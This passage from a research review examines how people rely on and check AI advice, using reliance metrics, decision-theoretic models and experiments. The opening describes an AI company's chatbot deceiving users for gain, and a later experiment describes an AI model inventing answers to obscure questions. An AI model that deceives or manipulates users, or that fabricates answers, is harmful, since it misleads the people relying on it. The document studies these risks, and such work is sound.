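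The reply shows that the game can still apply to companies, but only at the level of the whole market. A company with millions of users won't change its chatbot because one of them checks more often. Each user can therefore take the rate of manipulation as given and check only when it is worthwhile for them. If all users do this, there will be too little checking to deter the company.

Deterrence also requires people to report the deception they find. With the numbers used earlier, a deceiver gains 1 from each success and loses 4 when caught, and a check catches half of all deceptive answers. Suppose the deceiver loses the 4 only when the user reports the deception publicly. If one in ten users who catch it do so, the average penalty falls to 0.4, and the deceiver still gains on average even if every user checks every answer. Checking can deter deception in this example only if more than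 a quarter of the users who catch it report it.

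## The view that telling good answers from bad matters more than the level of trust

Two people can accept the same share of an AI's answers and get very different results. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the example of an AI that makes ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven of them right. Two users each accept seven. One accepts the seven right ones, overrules the AI on the other three, and gets all ten decisions right. The other accepts the three wrong ones and four of the right ones, and gets four decisions right. Someone who accepted seven at random would get 5.8 decisions right on average.

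On this view, the aim should be to help people tell an AI's good answers from its bad ones, because this brings larger gains than changing their general level of trust. People who trust an AI more accept more of its answers, but the result depends on which answers they accept. In signal detection terms, trust shifts the criterion, which is how readily people accept an answer, and the ability to tell good answers from bad is sensitivity, or d′.

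Final accuracy doesn't measure how well people tell right recommendations from wrong ones either. With the same AI, people who accept half of its recommendations at random get half of their decisions right. Suppose one kind of help leads them to accept only 30% of the recommendations, all of them right, and another leads them to accept 90%, with the 10% they reject all being right too. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases, although the first group has become very good at spotting right answers and the second has become as bad at it as possible.

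Schoeffer and colleagues calculated the same figures for an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2021), in which the AI was right about 67% of the time. Participants in one group overruled it in 14 of every 100 cases. They corrected a mistake in four of those cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other ten, which is about what would have happened if they had overruled it at random.

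### Measuring which advice people follow

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a way to measure this. Ideally, people would follow all right advice and reject all wrong advice. To see how close someone comes, the researchers ask for an answer before showing the AI's advice and for a final answer afterwards. They then calculate two rates:

- Relative AI reliance: when the person started out wrong and the AI was right, how often the person switched to the right answer.
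- Relative self-reliance: when the person started out right and the AI was wrong, how often the person kept the right answer.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree 20 times, and the AI is right 12 times. If the person switches in 9 of those 12 cases and holds firm in 6 of the other 8, both rates are 75%. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the person with advice does better than both the person alone and the AI alone, so neither rate has to be 100%. This person meets that standard, with 15 right answers, compared with 12 for the AI and 8 for the person's first answers.

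The researchers tested the measure on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right only half the time. Some participants also saw which words had influenced the AI.

| | Switched to right advice | Kept a right answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 30% | 72% |
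| Advice with highlighted words | 39% | 69% |

Participants kept 72% of their right answers when the advice was wrong, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the same participants also kept 70% of their wrong answers when the advice was right. They therefore followed 30% of right advice and 28% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of only about 0.04. They mostly disliked changing their minds. With the highlighted words, d′ was still low at about 0.23, and the rise in right advice followed, from 30% to 39%, was only borderline significant. Neither group met the standard for appropriate reliance.

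People who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch to correct advice, but also more likely to give up a correct answer. We would expect this if trust changes how readily people accept advice (their criterion) but not how well they tell good advice from bad (their sensitivity).

Explanations often have the same effect. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that people who saw explanations with examples followed more correct advice but also gave up more of their own correct answers. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, an experiment in which 126 people classified images, those who saw explanations with confidence scores followed less correct advice but gave up fewer of their own correct answers.

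A single overall score hides such trade-offs. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of advice that people handled correctly by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but didn't measurably help people tell right advice from wrong. People overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. When an AI is usually right, this kind of score rises whenever people accept more of its advice, even if they get no better at telling right from wrong.

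### When the person and the AI agree at the start

Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case in which the person's first answer matches the AI's. If someone thinks a review is fake, hears that the AI agrees, and sticks with "fake", nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves. Leaving these cases out is reasonable, but it means their measure misses mistakes the person and the AI share.

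Raees and Papangelis compare how three methods classify such a case. An older method counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, including this one. Schemmer's method records nothing. A third, which looks at whether the AI's influence helps or harms, records "detrimental reliance". Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, ten used the older method, ten used Schemmer's and two used the third, so over-reliance figures from different experiments may not be comparable.

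Shared mistakes can be a large part of all mistakes. If a person is right 70% of the time, an AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 6% of cases. In practice the overlap is probably larger, because some cases are hard for both people and AI systems. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, both were wrong in roughly 10% of cases, compared with the 7% expected if their errors were independent. Agreement between a person and an AI is therefore less reassuring than the AI's accuracy suggests.

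The method also requires people to do the task themselves before they see the advice. That is easy when the task is to look at a photograph of a mole. For the analysts' brief it would take ninety minutes, so the AI would save no time. Schemmer and colleagues add that answering first may make people more attached to their own answer, so their experiment may understate how readily people accept advice in ordinary use. Raees and Papangelis note that most of these measures come from tasks in which advice is simply right or wrong, which is often not true of text written by a language model.

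### Accepting too much, or accepting the wrong answers

Counting mistakes one answer at a time can suggest the wrong remedy. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers, 900 of them right, and a user accepts 855 of the right answers and 80 of the 100 wrong ones. The user makes 80 mistakes by accepting wrong answers and 45 by rejecting right ones, so over-reliance looks like the main problem. But accepting every answer would have led to 100 mistakes instead of 125, so this user would do better by accepting more.

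Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, avoid this contradiction by separating how often a user follows the AI from how well the user chooses when to follow it. They define the level of reliance as the share of disagreements in which the user goes with the AI. They also compare the user with an imaginary rational user who makes the best possible use of the same information.

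Suppose a user and an AI disagree 100 times. Sixty of the disagreements are about figures, where the AI is right 80% of the time, and 40 are about office politics, where it is right 30% of the time. The user follows the AI on 50 of the questions about figures and 20 of those about politics.

| | Follows the AI | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 100 times | 60 |
| Rational user | 60 times | 76 |
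| Rational user who has to follow the AI 70 times | 70 times | 72 |
| Actual user | 70 times | 62 |

The rational user follows the AI on figures and ignores it on politics. The actual user gets 14 fewer answers right. Four of these are lost by following the AI on ten too many questions, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 10 are discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by 16, the most extra right answers anyone could get compared with always following the better of the two advisers. The actual user gets only 2 of those 16. Following the AI on ten fewer questions would gain at most 4 more right answers, while following it just as often but on the best questions would gain 10.

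This approach also shows when the level of reliance hardly matters. If a person and an AI are equally good at everything, how often the person follows the AI makes no difference. An experimenter who measured only how far the person's rate of reliance was from some ideal would then be recording harmless differences.

Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse three earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan (2019), people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational user would have gained very little by considering a human's judgement. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together. Participants told the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those shown a heatmap of important words, but a similar reliance loss. The smaller discrimination loss is surprising,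 since the accuracy figure was the same for every review and couldn't help participants tell which ones the AI had got wrong.

Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people questions from the American law school admission test, along with advice from an AI chosen to be about as good at them as the people were. People with advice did better than people alone or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had led people to follow the AI too often. In the reanalysis, people did follow it too often, but this did little harm, and most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

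In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others had to make their own first. Those who predicted first came closer to the best level of reliance on the AI but were slightly worse at telling when it was right.

These results depend on how much a rational user could have known. Nearly every case in the experiments was unique, so the main calculation lets the rational user learn from the same outcomes that user is trying to predict. This overstates how well a rational user could do and may exaggerate discrimination loss, since some of the AI's errors may be impossible to foresee. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which tends to understate how well a rational user could do, and reached the same conclusions.

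### A formula for taking advice

Berger and colleagues turn the argument into a formula for a person's accuracy with advice. Suppose there are two possible answers, the person is right with probability h, and the AI is right with probability a. The person keeps any answer the AI agrees with. When they disagree, the person accepts a share r of right advice and a share w of wrong advice.

The person can end up with the right answer in three ways. Both may be right from the start, which has probability h × a if their errors are independent. The person may be right and reject wrong advice, which has probability h × (1 − a) × (1 − w). Or the person may be wrong and accept right advice, which has probability (1 − h) × a × r. The accuracy with advice is the sum:

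h × a + h × (1 − a) × (1 − w) + (1 − h) × a × r

With h = 0.7 and a = 0.8, both are right in 56% of cases. The AI alone is right in another 24%, the person alone in 14%, and neither in 6%. Someone who never accepts advice is right 70% of the time, and someone who always accepts it is right 80% of the time. A person who accepts 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice reaches

0.56 + 0.14 × 0.6 + 0.24 × 0.8 = 0.836

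or about 84%. This person has a d′ of about 1.1. Even with perfect discernment, accuracy could not go above 94%, because advice can't correct the mistakes that both make.

### A second opinion from someone who hasn't seen the advice

Berger and colleagues propose a way to use AI without asking people to judge its advice, which they may be bad at. A person and an AI answer separately, and if they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. The second person only has to be good at the task, not at knowing when to believe an AI.

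If both people are right with probability h and all errors are independent, the accuracy is

h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

With the same numbers as before, this comes to 82.6%, slightly worse than the discerning user's 84% but better than the 80% from accepting everything. The second person would have to step in for 38% of cases.

Berger and colleagues tested the idea by recombining answers people had already given in the ten datasets. On average, the tie-breaking method was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people with AI advice. It did better in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. The gain was 8 points for the least accurate third of people and 1.9 for the most accurate third. People paired with a strong tie-breaker improved a great deal, but those paired with a weak one did slightly worse than with ordinary AI advice. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest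 reserving experienced staff, such as senior doctors, for the disagreements.

The method uses more of people's time, because it needed the second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Like Schemmer's measure, it suits quick judgements better than long pieces of work, because somebody has to do the task without the AI first.

Berger and colleagues explain the gain by saying that people can't tell right advice from wrong well enough and don't accept enough of it. Their averages suggest that the second reason matters more.

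| When the first person and the AI disagree | Sides with the AI when it is right | Sides with the AI when it is wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the advice | 34% | 20% | 0.43 |
| A second person, without seeing it | 71% | 53% | 0.48 |

The second person was hardly better than the first at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but sided with the AI much more often. This improved the results because the AI was right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements. Always following the AI would have resolved about as many disagreements correctly as asking a second person did. These are averages over very different tasks, and the tie-breaking method did beat the AI in some datasets. But much of the method's advantage seems to come from correcting people's reluctance to accept advice.

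A tie-breaker can lower accuracy when the AI is much better than people. In the hotel review data, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so the formula gives only about 69% for the tie-breaking method. Berger and colleagues also compared the method with 16 versions of AI advice that came with explanations or information about accuracy. The tie-breaking method did better in 11, about equally well in two, and worse in three, all three of them on hotel reviews. The version that beat it most clearly, by 6 points, included information about how accurate the AI was.

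### Why users still need a default

People who can't tell good answers from bad still have to do something with them. Schemmer and colleagues accept that if an AI's errors follow no pattern that a person could notice, the person should always follow whichever of the two is right more often. Schoeffer and colleagues prove a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. If a user has no discernment and the AI is right with probability a, a user who accepts a share A of its answers will be right with probability

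A × a + (1 − A) × (1 − a)

If an AI is right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers, a user who can't tell its good answers from its bad ones will on average be right 30% of the time when accepting nothing, rising steadily to 70% when accepting everything. Such a user can beat the AI only by luck, which can make the results of a small experiment misleading. If the AI gets seven of ten questions right, someone who accepts seven of its answers at random and overrules the other three has an 18% chance of beating it.

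The default level of trust matters even for people with some discernment. Suppose the person who is right 70% of the time, with an AI that is right 80% of the time, accepts 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, the average rates in Berger's datasets. Their accuracy is about 75%, while accepting everything would give them 80%. The best they could do with the same d′ is 80.4%, by accepting 93% of right advice and 85% of wrong advice. Nearly all of that improvement comes from accepting more. Raising d′ to 1.1 would then add about 3 points.

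Discernment matters more than the level of trust for some groups but not for others. People who answered the law school questions lost little by following the AI too often, and had much more to gain from choosing better when to follow it. Many people in Berger's datasets would have gained more by simply accepting more advice, which is easier to teach than discernment.

The best default also depends on the stakes, which accuracy doesn't measure. In the example with accuracies of 70% and 80%, the AI is right in 24 of every 38 disagreements, so following it leads to fewer mistakes than ignoring it. But if wrongly following the AI does twice as much harm as wrongly ignoring it, the better default is to ignore it.

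Users can also check the answer, which is often the most practical way to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Disagreement with the AI helps show where checking is most useful. In the same example, the AI is wrong in 37% of the cases where the person disagrees with it and in about 10% of those where they agree. Using the time losses from Lijo's model, where a missed error wastes 600 minutes, the best checking time is about 19 minutes after a disagreement and 12 minutes after an agreement.

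## Whether people adjust their checking to error rates and stakes

The checking times calculated so far are the ones users should choose. When researchers ask people how they check AI answers, the habits they describe sound roughly right. In the survey behind *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of people said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check an AI's answers. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 Americans, many of whom said they check AI output, for example against other online sources. But *When Should I Trust This?* also concluded that people don't check consistently. Because people tend to overstate how careful they are, experiments give better evidence than surveys.

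Most of the theory predicts that users will check more when errors are more likely and when a missed error does more harm. (In the inspection game, higher stakes instead change how often the deceiver deceives, but no AI in the experiments below had anything to gain from deception.) When errors are easier to find, the best checking time can be longer or shorter, but fewer errors should escape either way. Counting the wrong answers people accept can test this last prediction, but the first two are better tested by measuring checking itself, which few experiments do.

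### When errors are easier to find

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of these ideas with 731 people in five studies. Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Participants who saw only the suggestion had to solve the maze to check it. Other participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. The route went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong, so they could check the suggestion by following the line.

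The mazes came in three sizes: easy (10 × 10 squares), medium (25 × 25) and hard (50 × 50). In the first study, half of the 340 participants saw the route. In the second, another 170 people got the route as written directions ("left, up, right"), which take much longer to follow. The table shows differences in over-reliance as estimates from a statistical model, not percentage points. Where the interval includes zero, there may be no difference.

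| More over-reliance with | Than with | Estimated difference (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium mazes, no route | Easy mazes, no route | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
| No route, easy mazes | Drawn route, easy mazes | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| No route, medium mazes | Drawn route, medium mazes | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| No route, hard mazes | Drawn route, hard mazes | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Written route, medium mazes | Drawn route, medium mazes | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
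| Written route, hard mazes | Drawn route, hard mazes | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |

The drawn route made no clear difference in small mazes, which people could solve quickly without it. In hard mazes it saved a lot of work, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why explanations had failed to reduce over-reliance in earlier experiments, where reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

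In a third, exploratory study, the route turned blue after it went through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests people seldom follow advice they can see is wrong.

These results fit the prediction, but they don't show that anyone decided to check more. A person who barely looks can spot the error when a blue line reveals it, and a person who works hard at a maze of 2,500 squares may still get lost. A count of accepted wrong answers therefore mixes people who didn't check with people who checked but missed the error. The same problem affects *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a small pilot study of people solving maths and other problems with AI. Verification tended to weaken as the problems needed more intricate reasoning, but only 68.2% of participants thought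 they could verify the AI's output on difficult problems.

### When mistakes cost more

The fourth maze study is better evidence that people choose how much to check, because only the pay differed between the two halves of the session. All 114 participants worked on hard mazes, earning a bonus of 1 cent for each correct answer in one half and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger, with an estimated difference of 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46). The drawn route, which made errors easier to find, had a larger effect in the same study, at 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36).

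These people had little financial reason to check. The standard pay in these studies was $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. The AI was right 80% of the time, so a perfect check would raise the chance of earning the bonus by 20 percentage points. That is worth 10 cents, or 30 seconds of work, if the bonus is 50 cents, but only about half a second of work if it is 1 cent. Someone who cared only about money would never check a hard maze for the small bonus, and might not for the large one.

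Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, make this reasoning into a rule. Suppose the AI is right with probability P_AI and the person, after making an effort worth λ, with probability P_H. If a right answer earns γ and a wrong one loses β, the person does best to follow the AI whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose a person working alone would be right 85% of the time, an AI is right 70% of the time, doing the work takes effort worth 1 penny, and a right answer is worth 6 pence more than a wrong one. The effort is then worth about 17 percentage points of accuracy, so the person should follow the AI if it is right more than about 68% of the time. This AI is above that threshold, so the person should follow it even though it is worse at the task. If the stakes were ten times higher, the threshold would be about 83% and the person should do the work.

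In the experiment that accompanies this rule, Holstein and colleagues tested a different kind of incentive. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photos. For each photo, participants saw the AI's answer and a rough indication of its confidence, then either followed the AI or classified the photo themselves. One group earned 6 pence per right answer. A second group earned 3 pence per right answer, plus another 3 pence if they had classified the photo themselves. A third group also earned 3 pence per right answer, plus another 6 pence if they had classified the photo themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

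| | No bonus | Bonus on every picture | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI, all pictures | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Followed the AI where it was better than people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Followed the AI where people were better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Right answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

The overall figures give more weight to people who behaved consistently, which is why 13.0% can be lower than both of the figures below it. This weighting may exaggerate the drop, but the bonuses clearly made people follow the AI much less. Accuracy hardly changed. Holstein and colleagues report the small differences as statistically significant, but each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would not be significant in an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 people.

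The bonus on every picture mostly discouraged people from following the AI where it was better than they were. Without a bonus, they followed it 51 percentage points more often on those pictures than on the ones where people were better, compared with 14 points with the bonus. Many people also claimed the bonus by choosing to classify a picture themselves and then giving the AI's answer. The rate of matching answers was 45.4% with the bonus and 17.3% with no bonus. Some of these matches must be honest agreement, but several participants admitted copying the AI for the money.

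This shows that people readily change how much they rely on an AI when their pay depends on it. It doesn't show how they respond to higher stakes, because the bonus rewarded people for doing the work themselves and didn't make mistakes more harmful.

### When the AI errs more often

In the maze studies, the AI was equally accurate for everyone, and Vasconcelos and colleagues didn't tell participants how accurate it was. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 paper by Dell'Acqua, comes closer to testing the effect of the error rate. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to read 44 job applications each and pick out the applicants with strong mathematical ability. Recruiters worked alone or with an AI that was perfect, good or fairly poor, and those with an AI knew which kind they had. They all had to click to open each part of an application, so Dell'Acqua could measure how much they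 read as well as what they decided.

Recruiters with the poorer AI spent more time on the applications, made more effort and were less likely to accept the AI's choice automatically, as the theory predicts. They were also more accurate than recruiters with the better AI, mainly because of the more experienced recruiters. This goes beyond Lijo's model, in which a better AI leaves the share of escaped errors unchanged, and is closer to Huang and colleagues' result that a better AI can lead to more failures.

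Dell'Acqua explains the drop with a model in which workers judge the AI's reliability correctly. A worker can make an effort and always find the right answer, or accept the AI's recommendation without checking it. Suppose avoiding that effort is worth 10% as much as a right decision. The worker then accepts any recommendation that is at least 90% likely to be right. If the AI is useless, the worker checks everything and makes no errors. As the AI improves, the worker begins to accept recommendations that are up to 10% likely to be wrong, so errors appear. They disappear only when the AI is nearly perfect. The worker is better off throughout, because the effort saved outweighs the errors.

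Knowing which answers to doubt is more useful than knowing how often an AI errs overall. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether showing people an AI's uncertainty prompts them to check its answers. The 192 participants each got eight difficult medical questions with answers from an AI, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. They could search the web or open links before answering. Some saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, some a score for each step of the reasoning, some the uncertain words shaded red, and some none of these.

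The scores for each step made people search and open links less. Shading the words made them agree with the AI more. No display reliably improved accuracy. Current methods of estimating uncertainty often give high confidence scores to wrong answers, so the scores may have reassured people who would otherwise have checked. People may also have studied the scores instead of looking things up.

The pattern of an AI's errors can matter even when their number stays the same. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to decide whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions described colds as the most common human disease and dengue as very rare. Participants gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and could then change their own. They diagnosed 60 patients with each of two AIs. One AI was trained on equal numbers of cases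 of each disease, while the other was trained mostly on dengue cases and diagnosed dengue too often. The researchers chose the patients so that both AIs were right exactly half the time.

| | Balanced AI | AI that over-diagnosed dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 55% | 12% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 58% | 75% |

The overall error rate can't explain this, since it was 50% for both AIs. A user who tracked errors separately for each diagnosis would have reason to doubt the second AI when it diagnosed dengue and to believe it when it diagnosed a cold. But these participants didn't become more discerning. With the second AI, they gave up 25% of their right answers and corrected only 12% of their wrong ones. Compared with the balanced AI's advice, its advice also roughly doubled the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold.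 Over time they chose dengue more often even before seeing the AI's advice.

People often underweight base rates, and the experiment's evidence on this is also ambiguous. Before any advice, participants diagnosed dengue about 63 times for every 100 colds. Von Felten and colleagues see little neglect here, because participants chose dengue less often than colds. But that ratio is far too high for a disease with six locally acquired cases in Europe, the figure given in the instructions. Participants may reasonably have guessed that a test about three diseases would include many cases of each.

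### AI reviewers that knew the error rate

Lijo set the error rate directly and counted every check, but the reviewers were AI models, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The experiment had 540 sessions. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-sized Anthropic model, reviewed one-page briefs with nine figures each, and Lijo had planted a wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Lijo told it to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost. Checking all nine figures took 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

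In 120 reviews, Lijo told the model the true error rate. At 2%, the model checked nothing in about three-quarters of reviews. It checked every line in 54% of reviews at 5%, and in all reviews at 10% or more. The average number of lookups rose with the logarithm of the error rate, as the formula for optimal checking predicts. But in 96% of reviews the model made either no lookups or all nine, so the average rose mainly because full checks became more common.

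Checking a little would sometimes have been better than checking nothing or everything. In a separate test, one lookup caught 32% of the planted errors. At an error rate of 5%, a reviewer who checks nothing loses 30 minutes per brief on average, and one who checks everything loses 27. One lookup would reduce the loss to about 23 minutes.

Lijo then gave the model a false error rate. Across 40 briefs with a true error rate of 30%, the model made no lookups in 29 when told the rate was 3%, but it checked every brief when told the true rate. Errors got through in 22.5% of briefs with the false figure and in none with the true one. By the time estimates in the instructions, the false figure saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes of later work. Warning the model to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, its output described the 3% figure as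 unverified, yet it checked nothing.

Every review that looked up a line exposing the wrong figure corrected it, so the false belief let errors through only by reducing checking. That supports the logic of the theory, but the model was told the costs in its instructions and often wrote out the comparison before deciding. People seldom know the costs so exactly, and they also get tired and have interests of their own.

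### Whether low checking is a bias or a sensible saving

An experiment with consultants shows how hard it is to tell whether people check AI advice too little, and why. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The AI was GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, so the results are weak evidence of what AI can do now. The researchers chose one task because it looked like ordinary consulting work but GPT-4 handled it badly. The 373 consultants given this task had to analyse figures and read interviews to solve a business problem.

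| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and an overview of prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time (minutes) | 37.7 | 30.9 | 26.2 |
| Average rating for quality and coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Consultants with AI worked faster but were wrong more often, and graders rated their answers higher. Lijo calculates that using AI on this task was worthwhile only if a wrong answer would take less than about 48 minutes to fix.

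Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that the consultants relied on the AI too much because they couldn't see that this task was beyond it. If so, they checked too little because of a mistaken belief, and telling people how often the AI is wrong would help. The overview of prompting may have strengthened that belief. The group given the overview did worse than the other AI group, and stakes can't explain the difference because they were the same for both. But a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in twelve, and the overview may have changed how people used the AI as well as how much they trusted it.

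The consultants may instead have saved effort sensibly, because a wrong answer in an experiment harms no client. They did have some reason to try, since everyone who made an honest effort, except the bottom 5%, received recognition that counted towards annual bonuses, and supervisors heard about the top 20%. But about 105 of the 373 consultants got the answer wrong, and the bottom 5% is only about 19 people. If the ranking covered this task alone, most of those who were wrong still received the recognition. If so, the consultants would check more carefully for a real client, and telling them the error rate would change little.

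The data cannot separate the two readings. In Lijo's formula, the best checking time depends on the believed error rate multiplied by the time saved by catching an error. A consultant who thinks the AI errs on 5% of tasks and that catching an error saves 600 minutes will check for as long as one who thinks it errs on 50% and that catching an error saves 60. Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured total time and right answers, so they could observe the product but neither the believed error rate nor the believed saving. The comparison with consultants who had no AI doesn't help, because they had no AI answers to check. Some consultants may also have checked carefully and failed to find the error.

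The maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues show that people over-rely on AI less when more money is at stake, so over-reliance isn't an unavoidable habit. But the studies don't show whether people know how often the AI errs, because even a user who badly underestimates the error rate should check more when the stakes rise. In Lijo's model, if both users already do some checking, doubling the saving from catching an error adds the same number of minutes of checking for someone who believes the error rate is 2% as for someone who correctly believes it is 20%.

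Even when checking less makes sense for a worker, it may not make sense for the employer. In Huang and colleagues' model, an employer who loses more from mistakes than the worker does would want more checking.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

Lijo suggests that an experiment could separate the two readings by varying the stakes or by telling participants the error rate. Varying both independently would show more. Suppose an AI errs on 20% of tasks and an error takes 5 minutes to find on average. Half of the participants learn the error rate and half don't. Within each half, some lose 100 minutes' pay for missing an error and others lose 1,000 minutes' pay. The table shows how long two kinds of people should check, according to Lijo's formula, assuming repairs take no time.

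| | 100 minutes at stake | 1,000 minutes at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Already believes 20%, told or not | 6.9 minutes | 18.4 minutes |
| Believes 2%, not told | 0 minutes | 6.9 minutes |
| Believed 2%, then told 20% | 6.9 minutes | 18.4 minutes |

The figure is 6.9 minutes both for a well-informed person with little at stake and for an over-trusting person with a lot at stake, and the consultants' data have the same ambiguity. Comparing all four groups can separate the two explanations. If people already have a good idea of the error rate and are saving effort, telling them the rate will change nothing, and only the stakes will matter. If they trust the AI too much, telling them the rate will make them check longer at either level of stakes. If they barely check even when they know the rate and have a lot to lose, neither explanation is enough.

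Participants might not believe the stated error rate, so the researchers should also ask participants for their own estimates. Testing several stated rates, all true, would show whether people check gradually more as the rate rises or switch between checking nothing and checking everything, as Lijo's AI reviewers did.

The experiment would also need to record how long each person spent checking, apart from the time spent reading the question and writing an answer. Two people can accept the same wrong answer, one after a glance and the other after checking the sources for ten minutes. Knowing the error rate might help the person who only glanced, but the person who checked needs errors that are easier to find. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier experiments by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance, and lists a maze experiment with AI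 advice under reliance alone.

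## Whether people rely on AI too much or too little

Experiments that track which AI answers people accept have produced opposite main findings. In some, people accepted wrong answers from an AI and did worse than people who had no AI. In others, people with an AI would have done better by accepting everything it suggested.

Older experiments mostly compared people using AI with people or AI systems working alone. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people using AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to lose accuracy when the AI was better than the people, and to gain accuracy when the people were better. The overall average can't show whether people relied on AI too much or too little, because accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice both lower performance.

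To tell whether people rely on AI too much or too little, a study needs a benchmark for the right amount of reliance, and four newer studies each chose a different one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) asked people about film details that the AI nearly always got wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) had people make judgments such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe, with or without help from a model. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) studied fact-checking. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) followed expert quiz players who had AI teammates.

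| Study | How often the AI was right | Did people answer before seeing its advice? | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Almost never | No | What people did without AI |
| Shi and colleagues | About 65% of the time | No | How often people without help got right what the AI got wrong |
| Agarwal and colleagues | As often as its stated confidence implied | No | The accuracy of simply following the AI |
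| Gor and colleagues | 59% of the time, for an AI picked at random | Yes | Adopting every right answer and never giving one up |

### Wrong answers to obscure questions

Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions, such as what colour the turtle is in the animated film *Momo*, and could always reply that they didn't know. Some of them could consult the AI model Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers picked details that web pages seldom mention, so the model made up its answers.

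Deferring to a usually reliable AI can be a sensible way to save effort, so they wanted an AI that was nearly always wrong, so that deferring to it couldn't be an efficient way to get right answers.

In the first experiment, people without AI answered "I don't know" 36% of the time, and people with AI did so 6% of the time. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. In the repeat, the rates were 44% without AI and 3% with it.

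The other three experiments also recorded how often people were right. With no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2%. The advice therefore not only replaced "I don't know" with wrong guesses but also eliminated roughly two-thirds of the right answers people would have given on their own.

In those three experiments, half of the participants had money at stake. They earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

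| | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI advice on request** | | | | |
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
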